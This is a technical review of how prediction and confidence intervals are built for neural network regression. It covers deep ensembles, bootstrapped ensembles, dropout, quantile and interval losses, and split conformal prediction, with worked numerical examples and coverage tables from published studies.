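Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell proposed deep ensembles in 2017. Each of M networks, often five, has two outputs, a mean f̂ᵢ(x) and a noise variance σ̂ᵢ²(x). Training minimises, over the training cases, the sum of

log σ̂ᵢ²(x) + (y − f̂ᵢ(x))² / σ̂ᵢ²(x)

which is the negative log-likelihood of a normal distribution, apart from constants. A larger variance lowers the second term but raises the first, so the best value is the average squared error near x. All the networks train on the same cases, with different starting weights and a different order of examples. If m(x) is their average prediction, the 95% interval is

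m(x) ± 1.96 √( (1/M) Σ σ̂ᵢ²(x) + (1/M) Σ (f̂ᵢ(x) − m(x))² )

The first sum is the noise and the second is the spread. The interval's width can change as the noise changes with x, which K-StoNet's constant residual term does not allow.

The networks share a training set, so their spread leaves out the part of the model variance that comes from which data set was drawn. Epoch averaging has the same weakness in a stronger form, since late epochs share the starting weights too. Write v_data for the part from the data and v_run for the part from the training run. The average of M networks has variance

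v_data + v_run/M

and the spread estimates only v_run. Suppose that the noise variance is 1, v_data and v_run are both 0.1, and M is 5. The error on a new observation has variance 1 + 0.1 + 0.02 = 1.12. The interval uses 1 + 0.08 = 1.08 on average, because dividing by M instead of M − 1 shrinks the spread by a fifth. Coverage is 94.6%, so the omission hardly matters. The spread is larger than the run-to-run variance left in an average of five networks, and the excess makes up for most of the missing part. With scarce data the compensation fails. If v_data is 0.4, the error variance is 1.42, the interval still uses 1.08, and coverage falls to 91.3%.

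Monte Carlo dropout estimates model variance from a single network. Dropout switches off hidden units at random during training to prevent overfitting. In 2016, Gal and Ghahramani proposed keeping it on during prediction, running the same input through the network many times with different units off each time, and using the variance of the outputs as the model variance. The analyst then adds an estimate of the noise. The method needs no extra training, but the variance of the outputs depends on the share of units switched off, so an analyst who sets that share by hand also affects the width of the intervals.

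### Bootstrapped deep ensembles

Sluijterman, Cator and Heskes (2022), in *Confident Neural Network Regression with Bootstrapped Deep Ensembles*, add the missing v_data to a deep ensemble for 30% more training:

1. Train the M networks as usual, but save the state of each after 70% of the epochs.
2. For each network, simulate a new outcome at every training input, from a normal distribution with that network's own mean and variance.
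3. Return to the saved state and repeat the last 30% of the epochs with the simulated outcomes. This gives a second prediction, f̃ᵢ(x).

Training from scratch on the simulated outcomes would mix the effect of new data with the effect of a new random start. A network that resumes from a late point will probably settle into a slightly shifted version of the same solution, so the difference between its two predictions should come from the outcomes alone. The two variance terms are

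v_data ≈ (1/M) Σ (f̃ᵢ(x) − f̂ᵢ(x))²
v_run ≈ (1/(M − 1)) Σ (f̂ᵢ(x) − m(x))²

The confidence interval is m(x) ± t √(v_data + v_run/M), where t comes from Student's t distribution with M − 1 degrees of freedom. For five networks at the 95% level, t is 2.78, which allows for the uncertainty in a variance estimated from so few networks. The prediction interval comes from a short simulation that draws possible means from that t distribution, adds normal noise with the ensemble's average noise variance, and takes percentiles of the results.

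Sluijterman and colleagues trained 50 networks on 50 sets of simulated outcomes and compared the variance of the networks' predictions with v_data + v_run. On three of four problems the sum was within 5% of the measured variance, and on the fourth it was about a fifth too high. A plain deep ensemble leaves out the data's contribution, which was 37% to 49% of the estimated total. In another simulation, the data contributed more than the training run whenever there were fewer than 5,000 training cases.

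To measure coverage, they needed problems with a known answer, so they fitted a random forest, a collection of decision trees, to each of eight public data sets and treated it as the true f(x), with a second forest for the noise variance. They then simulated 100 sets of outcomes per problem and trained five networks on each. At every test input they measured pointwise coverage, which is how often the 80% intervals covered their targets over the 100 repetitions. Their score is the average squared difference between this coverage and 80%. The table gives its square root in percentage points, so 0 would mean exactly 80% coverage at every input. The dropout method in the comparison, Concrete Dropout, learns the share of units to switch off.

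| Data set | Cases | Prediction: bootstrapped ensemble | Prediction: deep ensemble | Prediction: dropout | Confidence: bootstrapped ensemble | Confidence: deep ensemble |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yacht | 308 | 16.7 | 20.7 | 19.2 | 33.2 | 37.4 |
| Boston | 506 | 15.5 | 18.7 | 12.2 | 27.9 | 33.2 |
| Energy | 768 | 8.9 | 11.4 | 7.7 | 20.0 | 25.9 |
| Concrete | 1,030 | 8.9 | 12.2 | 16.1 | 16.1 | 28.6 |
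| Wine | 1,599 | 9.7 | 12.2 | 24.9 | 9.4 | 16.1 |
| Kin8nm | 8,192 | 3.6 | 5.0 | 17.6 | 8.8 | 7.9 |
| Power | 9,568 | 2.8 | 2.6 | 4.6 | 29.2 | 34.6 |
| Naval | 11,934 | 4.9 | 4.4 | 3.3 | 14.5 | 19.0 |

The extra step improved the prediction intervals on six of the eight problems, by 1 to 4 points, and made almost no difference on the other two. The gains were small, as the worked example would suggest, because noise makes up most of a prediction interval. On the smallest data sets, coverage at a given input was still typically 12 to 21 points away from 80% for all three methods. Dropout was the best of the three on Boston, Energy and Naval, and by far the worst on Wine and Kin8nm.

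Sluijterman and colleagues also tested the plain bootstrap that Heskes used in 1996, though only its confidence intervals, which did very badly. Judging by the score on Kin8nm, the 80% intervals almost never contained the true mean, although they were nearly as wide as the deep ensemble's (0.12 against 0.14). Bootstrap networks train on only 63% of the distinct cases, and their prediction errors were often about 20% larger. That handicap seems too small to explain such poor coverage, so the result is weak evidence against Heskes's full procedure, which also uses each network's left-out cases to decide when to stop training it.

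### Extra-neural networks

The bootstrap gives each network less data, and a deep ensemble gives every network the same structure. Calvo-Pardo, Mancini and Olmo (2021), in *Ensemble Predictors for Deep Neural Networks*, try to avoid both limitations. They randomly delete hidden units from each network before training, then train what remains on all the data from its own random start. They call the result an extra-neural network, after a similar method for decision trees. Unlike in dropout, each network's deletions are permanent.

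Their interval for an ensemble of T networks is

m(x) ± z √(s²(x)/T + σ̂²)

where s²(x) is the variance of the predictions, σ̂² is the mean squared error, and z is 1.96 for 95% and 1.645 for 90%. They simulated 1,200 training cases and 300 test cases from a function with five inputs, and fitted networks with five hidden units. The table shows the share of test outcomes inside the intervals with T = 70.

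| Units removed or switched off | Extra-neural, 95% | Dropout, 95% | Extra-neural, 90% | Dropout, 90% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5% | 96% | 96% | 90% | 93% |
| 1% | 96% | 96% | 90% | 92% |
| 5% | 96% | 100% | 91% | 99% |
| 10% | 96% | 99% | 91% | 98% |
| 20% | 96% | 100% | 90% | 100% |

Intervals from a bootstrap of 70 networks had coverage of 96% and 92%. Calvo-Pardo and colleagues conclude that the extra-neural network gives correct intervals at any reasonable deletion rate, while dropout gives them only at the right rate.

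The simulation supports the conclusion about dropout better than the one about extra-neural networks. Calvo-Pardo and colleagues computed σ̂² from the errors on the test cases, so the same outcomes set the width of the intervals and tested their coverage. The test error already contains noise, bias and model variance, so ±1.96σ̂ covers about 95% of roughly normal errors however poor the network is. In a second simulation the noise variance was about 0.5 and the dropout network's mean squared error was 20, but its 95% intervals still covered 96% of outcomes. Dividing the spread by 70 makes the ensemble term negligible, so the coverage of the extra-neural network is little evidence of whether an ensemble can measure model variance. Dropout adds its whole spread to a test error that already includes the model error, which explains why its intervals became too wide as the dropout rate rose.

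Dividing by T also assumes that the networks' errors are independent, which they cannot be because the networks share a training set. Calvo-Pardo and colleagues checked this assumption by resampling the test cases while holding each network's weights fixed, and found correlations close to zero. But an error that all the networks learned from the training data stays constant in this check, so it doesn't show up in those correlations.

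### Ensembles of small subsamples

Schupbach and colleagues account for the shared data with a theorem. They train each network on a small random subsample of k of the n cases, drawn without replacement, and average the predictions. Such an average is a U-statistic, which is an average of one function over many subsamples. Its variance for an ensemble of m networks is approximately

(k²/n) ζ₁ + ζₖ/m

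where ζₖ is the variance of one network's prediction and ζ₁ is the covariance between two networks whose subsamples have exactly one case in common. More networks shrink the second term only. The first is the part that comes from the data, which the spread of a deep ensemble leaves out.

Estimating ζ₁ requires training many networks. Schupbach and colleagues pick one case, train 1,000 networks on subsamples that all include it, and average their predictions. They repeat this for 50 different cases, training 50,000 networks in all, and take the variance of the 50 averages. Each network is trained on only 31 of 1,000 cases because the theory requires the subsample size k to be small compared with √n. Here k²/n is 0.96, so the part of the variance due to the data is almost equal to ζ₁.

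Schupbach and colleagues built 500 confidence intervals at the 95% level for each of three known functions. Coverage was close to 95% for a straight line and a simple curve, but lower for a function with five inputs. It also dropped near the edges of the input range, even though the intervals were wider there, because the networks were badly biased. The intervals are for the mean only, and Schupbach and colleagues leave prediction intervals to future work.

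### Pertinent intervals

Pan and Politis, in a 2016 paper on time series, bootstrap the whole prediction error in one step, so that nobody has to estimate two variances and add them. The error on a new observation is

R = Y − Ŷ = ε + A

where A = f(x) − f̂(x) is the estimation error. If the fitted network plays the part of the truth, each round of retraining produces an artificial copy of this error, R* = ε* + A*, with A* = f̂(x) − f̂*(x). The percentiles of R* replace those of R. Pan and Politis call such an interval pertinent if the noise distribution converges to the true one, A* behaves like A in large samples, and ε* and A* are independent, as ε and A are. *Prediction Inference of Time Series with Standard ReLU Deep Neural Networks* applies this to networks that forecast a series from its own recent values:

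1. Fit the network f̂ and keep its residuals, shifted to have mean zero.
2. Simulate a new series of the same length, by adding a randomly chosen residual to f̂'s forecast at each step. Retrain on this series to get f̂*.
3. Put the real latest observations back in place. Simulate the next value from f̂ plus a random residual, and subtract the forecast that f̂* makes from the same observations. The result is one R*.
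4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, usually 1,000 times. Add the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of R* to the real forecast.

The steps use resampled residuals, so the noise does not have to be normally distributed. Simulating the series forward also preserves the dependence between successive values, which drawing cases at random would destroy.

In one test, the next value depended on the sine of the sum of the previous ten. With 500 observations and a nominal level of 95%, a network's pertinent interval covered 95.5% of next values over 1,000 simulated series. The same procedure with a kernel estimate, which averages outcomes at similar past inputs, covered 89.8%, so retraining does not make up for a poor fit to the function. For both models, the pertinent intervals tended to be longer and to cover more often than intervals without retraining, most clearly in short series.

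The proof that network intervals are pertinent assumes that the estimation error, suitably scaled, converges to a limiting distribution as the series grows. Nobody has shown this for such networks with dependent data. Unlike Heskes's intervals, these also use training residuals, which can understate the noise.

*Prediction Inference for Hybrid Models on Realized Volatility Forecasting* describes a case where retraining took too much computation. The model feeds the parameters of standard volatility formulas into an LSTM, a neural network for sequences, and forecasts how much a price will fluctuate over the next five days. Its bootstrap simulates future shocks but does not refit the network. The table gives the coverage of 95% intervals over 500 simulated series for the version with the most accurate forecasts.

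| Interval | 250 observations | 500 observations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Normal shocks | 88.4% | 90.2% |
| Shocks drawn from the residuals | 91.4% | 92.4% |
| Drawn from the residuals, widened using past misses | 93.0% | 94.8% |

The simulated shocks had heavier tails than a normal distribution, which explains the gain in the second row. The widening in the third row is based on conformal prediction. When the volatility process drifted over time, the same three intervals covered 86.4%, 89.0% and 90.8% with 500 observations, so a longer series did not help in that case.

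### Calibrated intervals

Wu and Politis allow for estimation error in another way, by training many networks without resampling the data. They place 200 evenly spaced points across the range of the training outcomes. For each point, they code outcomes at or below it as 1 and the rest as 0, then train a network on these codes to estimate the probability that y falls at or below the point. Together, the 200 outputs for a new x estimate the distribution of y. The outputs should rise from the lowest point to the highest, and a correction step ensures that they do. In the recommended version, the interval runs from the highest point with an estimated probability of at most 2.5% to the lowest point with an estimated probability of at least 97.5%.

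The table compares this with the benchmark interval, which is built from an estimated mean and variance and undercovered in the earlier simulations. The networks have two hidden layers, the nominal level is 95%, and the ideal width is 3.92.

| Units per layer | Benchmark, 2,000 cases | Calibrated, 2,000 cases | Width | Benchmark, 10,000 cases | Calibrated, 10,000 cases | Width |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
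| 10 | 91.6% | 95.1% | 4.66 | 91.8% | 95.2% | 4.28 |
| 20 | 90.6% | 95.6% | 5.16 | 91.9% | 95.0% | 4.43 |
| 30 | 89.9% | 96.2% | 5.56 | 91.6% | 95.1% | 4.61 |
| 40 | 89.3% | 96.6% | 5.81 | 91.2% | 95.2% | 4.75 |
| 50 | 88.7% | 96.8% | 5.95 | 90.8% | 95.3% | 4.83 |

Calibration brings coverage to 95% or above at every size, but it widens the intervals. With 50 units and 2,000 cases, the calibrated intervals are 5.95 wide, while a perfect interval with the same 96.8% coverage would be 4.29 wide. Larger networks lowered the benchmark's coverage and widened the calibrated intervals, and more data reduced both effects.

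Rounding outward to the next grid point explains little of the extra width, because it adds at most two grid steps, or about 1% of the range of outcomes. Most of the extra width probably comes from errors in the estimated probabilities, which are hardest to get right in the tails. The method does not tie the extra width to the size of v. Another version, which picks the shortest interval with an estimated probability of 95%, covered only 92.5% to 93.9% of outcomes, so coverage depends on how the analyst chooses the ends of the interval.

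### Bias and cost

Sluijterman and colleagues tracked one network's error at individual test inputs over their 100 simulations. At most inputs the errors centered on zero, as the method assumes, but at some the network was consistently wrong. Confidence intervals there can have very low coverage, because the spread of the networks' predictions does not reflect an error they all share.

A bootstrap can detect bias if it simulates outcomes from the fitted network, but not if it redraws the original cases. Suppose that f has a peak of height 10 and that training flattens it to 8. Outcomes simulated from the fitted network then have a peak of 8, and retraining flattens it to 6.4 if the proportion stays the same. This drop of 1.6 reveals most of the true bias of 2. Pertinent intervals account for this drop because A* includes it. If the analyst redraws the original cases instead, the data still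 contain the peak of 10, every network flattens it to about 8, and no drop appears. Calvo-Pardo and colleagues suggest correcting a bootstrap prediction to 2f̂(x) minus the average of the retrained networks. That would give 9.6 with simulated outcomes, but about 8 with the redrawn cases they use. Neither kind of bootstrap helps if the network misses the peak altogether, as in the oscillating curve of Jiménez and colleagues, because the fitted function then has no peak for retraining to flatten.

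These methods differ far more in training computation than in coverage. A bootstrapped deep ensemble of five takes as much computation as training 6.5 ordinary networks, the calibrated intervals need 200 networks, a pertinent interval needs 500 to 1,000, and the subsample method used 50,000 very small ones. The networks can train in parallel, which saves time but not computation. For a model that takes days to train, only the ensembles of about five are realistic, and most of the width of their intervals comes from each network's own noise estimate. Unlike the jackknife+, which uses retrained networks to produce held-out errors, none of these methods guarantees average coverage for every distribution of the data.

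## Networks trained to output the ends of the interval

Most of the intervals described so far add and subtract a multiple of a standard deviation, which suits errors that are symmetric and roughly normal, but many outcomes are neither. Su, Ting and Ansel (2018), in *Tight Prediction Intervals Using Expanded Interval Minimization*, predicted the sale prices of internet domain names, which had a mean of $1,971, a median of $1,000 and a standard deviation of $3,380. The usual 95% interval for the prices as a whole runs from −$4,653 to $8,596, and about a third of it is below zero.

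Coverage alone may not reveal the problem. If the noise follows an exponential distribution with standard deviation 1, the mean ± 1.96 standard deviations contains 94.8% of outcomes, close to the intended 95%. But this interval is 3.92 wide, and every outcome it misses lies above it. A better interval contains 95% of outcomes with a width of 3.00.

A network can learn the two ends of the interval directly, with one output for the lower end and one for the upper end. This avoids assumptions about the error distribution. The ends need not be equally far from the prediction, and the width can vary with the input.

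### The pinball loss

Quantile regression, which Koenker and Bassett introduced in 1978, trains a model to predict a chosen percentile. For a 95% interval, one output usually predicts the 2.5th percentile and the other the 97.5th. Each minimises the pinball loss, which for a percentile level τ, a prediction q and an outcome y is

τ(y − q) if y ≥ q
(1 − τ)(q − y) if y < q

With τ = 0.95, every kilogram by which a patient's weight exceeds q adds 0.95 to the loss, and every kilogram by which it falls short of q adds 0.05. Suppose that, of 100 patients with the same scan, 90 weigh less than q and 10 weigh more. Raising q reduces the loss on the heavier patients by 10 × 0.95 = 9.5 per kilogram and increases it on the lighter ones by 90 × 0.05 = 4.5, so the total loss falls. If 97 weigh less than q and 3 weigh more, the reduction is 2.85 and the increase is 4.85, so the total loss rises. The two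 balance at 4.75 when 95 patients are below q and 5 are above. The loss is therefore lowest at the 95th percentile, whatever the shape of the distribution.

The 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles do not always give the narrowest 95% interval. For the exponential noise they are 3.66 apart, while the narrowest interval is 3.00 wide. Su and colleagues therefore searched over pairs of percentiles, which requires training more models.

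### Losses that combine coverage and width

Another option is to put coverage and width into the loss itself. Khosravi, Nahavandi and colleagues (2011), in *Lower upper bound estimation method for construction of neural network-based prediction intervals*, trained a network with two outputs on a loss that amounts to

loss = (W/r) × (1 + exp(λ × max(0, (1 − α) − C)))

where W is the average width, r is the range of the outcomes, and C is the share of training outcomes inside their intervals. The trade-off term λ sets how heavily a shortfall in coverage counts. C changes in jumps as an end passes an outcome, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. Khosravi and colleagues used simulated annealing, a form of random search, instead of the usual gradient descent.

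Pearce, Zaki and colleagues pointed out another flaw in *High-Quality Prediction Intervals for Deep Learning*. Because the width multiplies everything else, the loss is zero when every interval has zero width, and their networks occasionally ended up there. Their quality-driven loss adds the two parts instead:

loss = W_c + λ × n/(α(1 − α)) × max(0, (1 − α) − C)²

W_c is the average width of the intervals that contain their outcomes, so narrowing an interval that misses its outcome does not reduce the loss. The loss includes n, the number of cases in the training batch, because a coverage shortfall in a larger batch is stronger evidence that the network's true coverage is too low. A smooth approximation to C makes gradient descent possible.

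The coverage that training settles at depends on λ. At exactly 95% coverage the penalty has zero slope, but narrowing the intervals still lowers W_c, so the loss is lowest at a coverage below 95%. If the noise is normal with standard deviation 0.5, n is 100 and C equals the true coverage, minimising the loss gives coverage of 94.8% with λ = 1, 93.4% with λ = 0.1 and 86.1% with λ = 0.01. Chance variation between batches pushes coverage up, because a batch below 95% incurs a penalty and a batch above it brings no matching reduction.

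In practice the balance can be very delicate. Morales and Sheppard (2025), in *Dual Accuracy-Quality-Driven Neural Network for Prediction Interval Generation*, found that a weight of 0.021 on the coverage penalty left coverage below 40%, while a weight of 0.02105 made the intervals too wide. Their small batches may be part of the reason. Most had 16 cases, so C could not fall between 93.75% and 100%, whereas Pearce and colleagues assumed batches of more than about 50.

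Switching off the coverage penalty at the start of training, so that the rest of the network can settle first, doesn't help. *Selective Prediction Intervals* (2026), which uses a loss of this type, tried this for the first 20% of epochs. In some runs, it let the lower end of the interval rise above the upper end, and those runs never recovered.

Su and colleagues remove the trade-off term altogether. Their method, expanded interval minimization, has three steps:

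1. For each case in a batch, find the factor by which its interval would have to grow or shrink, about its center, to just reach the outcome. If the interval is 60 to 80 kg and the patient weighs 85 kg, the factor is 15/10 = 1.5.
2. Take the 90th percentile of these factors, for a 90% interval. Multiplying every width by it gives exactly 90% coverage in the batch.
3. Use the total width after this scaling as the loss.

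Shrinking every interval to zero width no longer minimizes the loss, because halving all the widths doubles the factor. For the same reason, the loss does not determine the overall size of the intervals, so Su and colleagues recommend setting the final scale on held-out data. They compared methods after rescaling each to exactly the same coverage. At 90%, their intervals for domain name prices averaged $2,756, against $3,437 for the next best method, an ensemble. Their intervals for the release years of songs averaged 21.3 years, against 22.5 for quantile regression. The comparison is a fair test of width, but it doesn't test whether any of the methods would have reached 90% coverage without rescaling.

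### Coverage on training data and on new data

All of these losses measure coverage on the training outcomes. A flexible network can move an end of the interval just far enough to include a particular training outcome, and a new outcome at a similar input may well fall outside it. Pearce and colleagues trained single networks on 200 simulated cases with three losses and tested them on 2,000 new cases. With every combination of loss and training method, the networks overfitted slightly and covered less than 95% of the new outcomes.

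The interval from a single network also leaves out model variance. Pearce and colleagues illustrate this with a network trained only at x = 1, where the correct upper end is 0.9. At x = 2, the network gives an upper end of 1.8. They therefore train an ensemble and set the upper end to the mean of the networks' upper ends plus 1.96 times their standard deviation, and the lower end to the mean of the lower ends minus 1.96 times their standard deviation.

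This widens the interval more than the usual formula does, because it adds standard deviations instead of variances. If the noise is normal, the model variance is 0.2σ² and the spread among the networks reflects all of it, the interval should cover about 99%. Yet the ensembles covered only 92% to 94% on three of ten public data sets, so either the ends the networks output were too close together or the spread among the networks missed much of the model variance.

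### A trade-off that adjusts itself

Morales and Sheppard replace the fixed λ with one that changes during training. Their method, DualAQD, first trains a network to predict the outcome, then a second network to output the ends. The first part of the second network's loss is the sum of the distances from the outcome to the two ends. This equals the width for an outcome inside the interval, and the width plus twice the distance to the nearest end for an outcome outside it. Minimising this part alone would move both ends to the median. The second part pushes the ends apart with a penalty that grows exponentially as the average distance from the outcomes to either end falls below the first network's largest error in the batch.

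λ multiplies the penalty and starts at 1. After each epoch it changes by η × (0.95 − training coverage), so it rises when the intervals contain too few training outcomes and falls when they contain too many. The user still has to choose η, but values from 0.001 to 0.1 gave results that did not differ significantly on any data set but one. Dropout during prediction, averaged over 100 passes, then allows for model variance.

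On eight public data sets, DualAQD had average coverage of at least 95%. Its intervals were significantly narrower than those of a quality-driven ensemble, an extension of that ensemble and a dropout method, except on one data set where the extension did about as well. But this coverage was measured on the same validation cases that Morales and Sheppard used to choose the final epoch and η. They looked for the narrowest intervals with 95% coverage on those cases, which favors networks whose validation coverage is high partly by luck. In a separate test on wheat yields, with a test year that differed from the training years, coverage on one field fell below 95%.

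### Why quantile regression undercovers

Few of these losses have proofs about coverage. Anand, Bandyopadhyay and Chandra (2024) prove in *Tube Loss* that intervals trained with their loss, which fits both ends together, reach the stated coverage as the amount of data grows without limit. The pinball loss has a similar guarantee. Neither result gives the coverage for a dataset of a given size.

In *Understanding the Under-Coverage Bias in Uncertainty Estimation*, Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) analyzed the pinball loss in a deliberately favorable setting. The outcome is a linear function of d inputs plus noise, the inputs are normally distributed, and the noise is independent of them. Every percentile of the outcome is then a linear function of the inputs, so a linear model has the right form. There are more training cases, n, than inputs. Bai and colleagues fit an upper bound at a level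 τ above 50% and define its coverage as the share of new outcomes at or below it.

They prove that the bound still covers too rarely. If n and d both grow while their ratio d/n stays at a small fixed value, coverage settles at approximately

τ − (τ − ½) × d/n

for any smooth noise distribution. With ten cases per input, a 90% upper bound has coverage of about 86%.

By symmetry, the same result holds for lower bounds. Subtracting the extra misses at both ends from the nominal 1 − α gives an interval coverage of approximately (1 − α)(1 − d/n).

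| Cases per input (n/d) | 90% upper bound | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 89.6% | 94.1% |
| 50 | 89.2% | 93.1% |
| 20 | 88.0% | 90.3% |
| 10 | 86.0% | 85.5% |

These losses are much larger than the loss from ignoring model variance around a fitted mean. With ten cases per input, ignoring it lowers the coverage of a 95% interval only to about 93.8%. The ends of an interval are harder to estimate than the mean because few outcomes lie near them. For normal noise, a 97.5th percentile estimated without assuming a distribution has about seven times the variance of the fitted mean.

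The shortfall comes mainly from errors in the coefficients, which make the bound too high at some inputs and too low at others. The effects on coverage do not cancel, just as those of uneven widths did not in Wu and Politis's simulations. With normal noise, a 90% bound that is 0.5σ too high for half the cases and 0.5σ too low for the other half covers only 87.3% on average.

Errors in the constant term can raise or lower coverage, depending on the noise. For normal noise, they lower it slightly. In the 86% example, Bai and colleagues' formula puts the constant about 0.04σ too low, which accounts for 0.7 of the four percentage points lost. Bai and colleagues also prove that small coefficient errors reduce coverage even when the inputs are not normal and the noise variance changes with the input, provided that the constant is known, τ is above 75%, and the distributions are suitably symmetric.

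Coverage is much worse when there are many more inputs than cases, because gradient descent reaches a function that passes exactly through every training outcome. If the noise is symmetric, a new outcome is about as likely to be above that function as below it, so coverage is close to 50% whatever the level τ.

### Tests on simulated and real data

Bai and colleagues checked the theorem on simulated data with 100 inputs and 200 to 5,000 cases. Coverage closely matched their exact formula. The simple approximation was accurate for almost all sample sizes at the 80% level, but at 90% and 95% it was accurate only when d/n was small.

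They then fitted 90% upper bounds to six real data sets, using a linear model and networks with two hidden layers. In one version of the larger network, training changed only the last layer. The table shows average coverage on test data over eight runs.

| Data set | Training cases | Linear | 512 units, last layer only | 64 units per layer | 512 units per layer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
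| Community | 1,599 | 88.6% | 87.9% | 76.5% | 63.1% |
| STAR | 1,728 | 89.5% | 88.1% | 83.1% | 69.7% |
| Bike | 8,708 | 89.6% | 89.3% | 88.8% | 87.7% |
| MEPS 21 | 12,524 | 90.0% | 89.2% | 83.8% | 73.1% |
| MEPS 19 | 12,628 | 90.1% | 89.0% | 85.5% | 78.6% |
| MEPS 20 | 14,032 | 90.1% | 89.6% | 86.5% | 80.8% |

Larger networks covered less on every data set. The linear model's coverage was close to 90% on all six, as the formula would suggest, because each has at least 16 cases per input.

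To isolate the effect of sample size, Bai and colleagues fitted the linear model to smaller and smaller subsets of the MEPS 20 data. Coverage was 89.8% with 100 cases per input and 87.2% with five. The results were almost the same (90.1% and 87.0%) when they simulated the outcomes from a fitted linear model, which guaranteed that the linear form was correct. A wrong model therefore can't be the main cause of the drop in coverage. The drop was also smaller than it would be under the theorem's assumptions, since the formula gives 82% for five cases per input.

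The theorem does not cover deep networks, and Bai and colleagues leave non-linear models to future work. Replacing the number of inputs in the formula with the number of weights does not predict coverage accurately. On the Community data, the version with only its last layer trained has 513 adjustable weights for 1,599 cases. The formula would give 77% coverage, but they measured 87.9%. The fully trained 512-unit network has a similar number of weights per case on Bike (about 31) and MEPS 21 (about 27), yet it lost 2 points of coverage on Bike and 17 on MEPS 21. The experiments show that undercoverage can be severe in large networks trained without a penalty on their weights, but not how severe it will be for a given network.

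Later theory has not filled this gap. *Deep Distributional Learning with Non-crossing Quantile Network* (2025) bounds how far a deep quantile network's expected pinball loss can exceed the best possible. The bound rises with the network's size and depth and falls with the number of training cases. Because it applies to the loss and not to coverage, it does not show whether the intervals will contain too many outcomes or too few.

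### Corrections for linear models

Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2025), in *Correcting the Coverage Bias of Quantile Regression*, confirmed the problem and looked for remedies. With 300 cases and 90 inputs, a 90% upper bound missed more than 20% of outcomes instead of the intended 10%. The formula gives a miss rate of 22%.

One remedy is to fit the bound at a level above the desired coverage. By the approximate formula, coverage of τ requires a level of (τ − ½d/n)/(1 − d/n), so a 90% bound with ten cases per input should be fitted at 94.4%. (Gibbs and colleagues print the denominator as 1 − ½d/n, which would lower the level instead of raising it.) Gibbs and colleagues choose the level by leave-one-out coverage, the share of training outcomes that fall below a bound when each is compared with one fitted without it. For a 90% bound this works up to d/n = 0.1. Beyond that, even a level close to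 100% gives too little coverage, and they have to add a penalty on the size of the coefficients. A 97.5% bound starts closer to 100%, so raising the level should stop being enough at a smaller d/n.

Gibbs and colleagues also tried adding a constant to the bound, again with a penalty, and refitting the model with a guessed outcome for each new case. According to *Characterizing the Training-Conditional Coverage of Full Conformal Inference in High Dimensions* (2025), the basic version of this refitting covers too often when there are many inputs, and Gibbs and colleagues adjust for that. On crime rates with 400 training cases and article shares with 200, all three corrections brought 90% intervals to about 90% coverage, while ordinary quantile regression fell further short as the number of inputs grew. Changing the level or adding a constant gave the narrowest intervals.

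Leave-one-out coverage would normally require fitting the model once for each case. Gibbs and colleagues obtain it from a single fit, using a by-product of the optimisation that indicates whether each outcome would have been covered if its case had been left out. This shortcut requires the loss to be convex, so that training cannot get stuck in a solution that is only locally best, which is true of a linear model but not of a deep network. Conformalized quantile regression avoids the difficulty by setting the added constant on data kept out of training.

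## Intervals set on held-out data

The methods so far build an interval from estimates of separate sources of error, so mistakes in those estimates carry over to the interval. An alternative is to treat the trained network as a black box, measure its errors on held-out cases, and make the interval wide enough to contain most of them. Those errors include the effects of noise, model variance and bias, so there is no need to estimate each one separately.

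The correction does not require the network's weights or training data, so it works for a network that somebody else trained. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) presents conformal prediction as a way to turn any rough measure of uncertainty, from any model, into intervals with guaranteed average coverage. The guarantee holds for any number of calibration cases and any distribution of the data.

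### Split conformal prediction

The most common version has four steps:

1. Divide the data into a training set and a calibration set of n cases, and train the network on the training set alone.
2. Compute a score for each calibration case. The simplest score is the absolute error, |y − f̂(x)|.
3. Sort the scores and take the k-th smallest, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up. Call it q.
4. For a new case, report f̂(x) ± q.

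Suppose that a body-weight network makes the following errors on ten held-out patients, in kilograms and in order of size:

0.8, 1.5, 2.1, 2.9, 3.4, 4.0, 4.8, 5.9, 7.2, 9.6

For an 80% interval, the rank is 11 × 0.8 = 8.8, rounded up to 9. The ninth smallest error is 7.2 kg, so a patient with a predicted weight of 80 kg gets an interval from 72.8 to 87.2 kg. For a 90% interval, the rank is 10 and the half-width is 9.6 kg. For a 95% interval, the rank would be 11, but there are only ten errors, so the interval is infinite. A finite 95% interval needs at least 19 calibration cases.

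The guarantee assumes that the cases are exchangeable, meaning equally likely to have come in any order. Independent draws from one population are exchangeable. The network trained on neither the ten calibration patients nor the new one, so the new patient's error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 (smallest) to 11 (largest). The 80% interval misses only if the new error ranks tenth or eleventh, so its coverage is 9/11, or 81.8%. Using the eighth smallest error would give coverage of 8/11, or 72.7%, even though that interval covers eight of the ten calibration patients.

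In general, coverage is k/(n + 1) if no two scores are equal, and this lies between 1 − α and 1 − α + 1/(n + 1). The argument holds for any noise distribution and any network, however accurate, provided the network has not trained on the calibration cases. The body-weight intervals that were calibrated on training cases covered only 75.5%. The argument also requires new cases to resemble the calibration cases, since otherwise the ranks are not equally likely.

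### The coverage of one calibrated network

The 9/11 figure is an average over calibration sets, but most users calibrate once. Their coverage is the share of all possible new errors that are no larger than their q. Replacing each error with its percentile among all possible errors turns the calibration errors into n random numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The coverage is the k-th smallest of these, which follows a Beta(k, n + 1 − k) distribution.

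With 100 calibration cases and a nominal level of 95%, k is 96 and coverage follows a Beta(96, 5) distribution, with a mean of 95.05% and a standard deviation of about 2.1 percentage points. About 44% of calibration sets give coverage below 95%, and 2.4% give coverage below 90%.

| Calibration cases | Rank used | Mean coverage | Standard deviation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 19 | 19 | 95.00% | 4.8 points |
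| 100 | 96 | 95.05% | 2.1 points |
| 500 | 476 | 95.01% | 1.0 points |
| 1,000 | 951 | 95.00% | 0.7 points |
| 10,000 | 9,501 | 95.00% | 0.2 points |

Angelopoulos and Bates suggest about 1,000 calibration cases for most purposes, which usually gives coverage between 88% and 92% at the 90% level. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) derives the same distribution of coverage and points out that a finite test set adds further randomness to the measured coverage.

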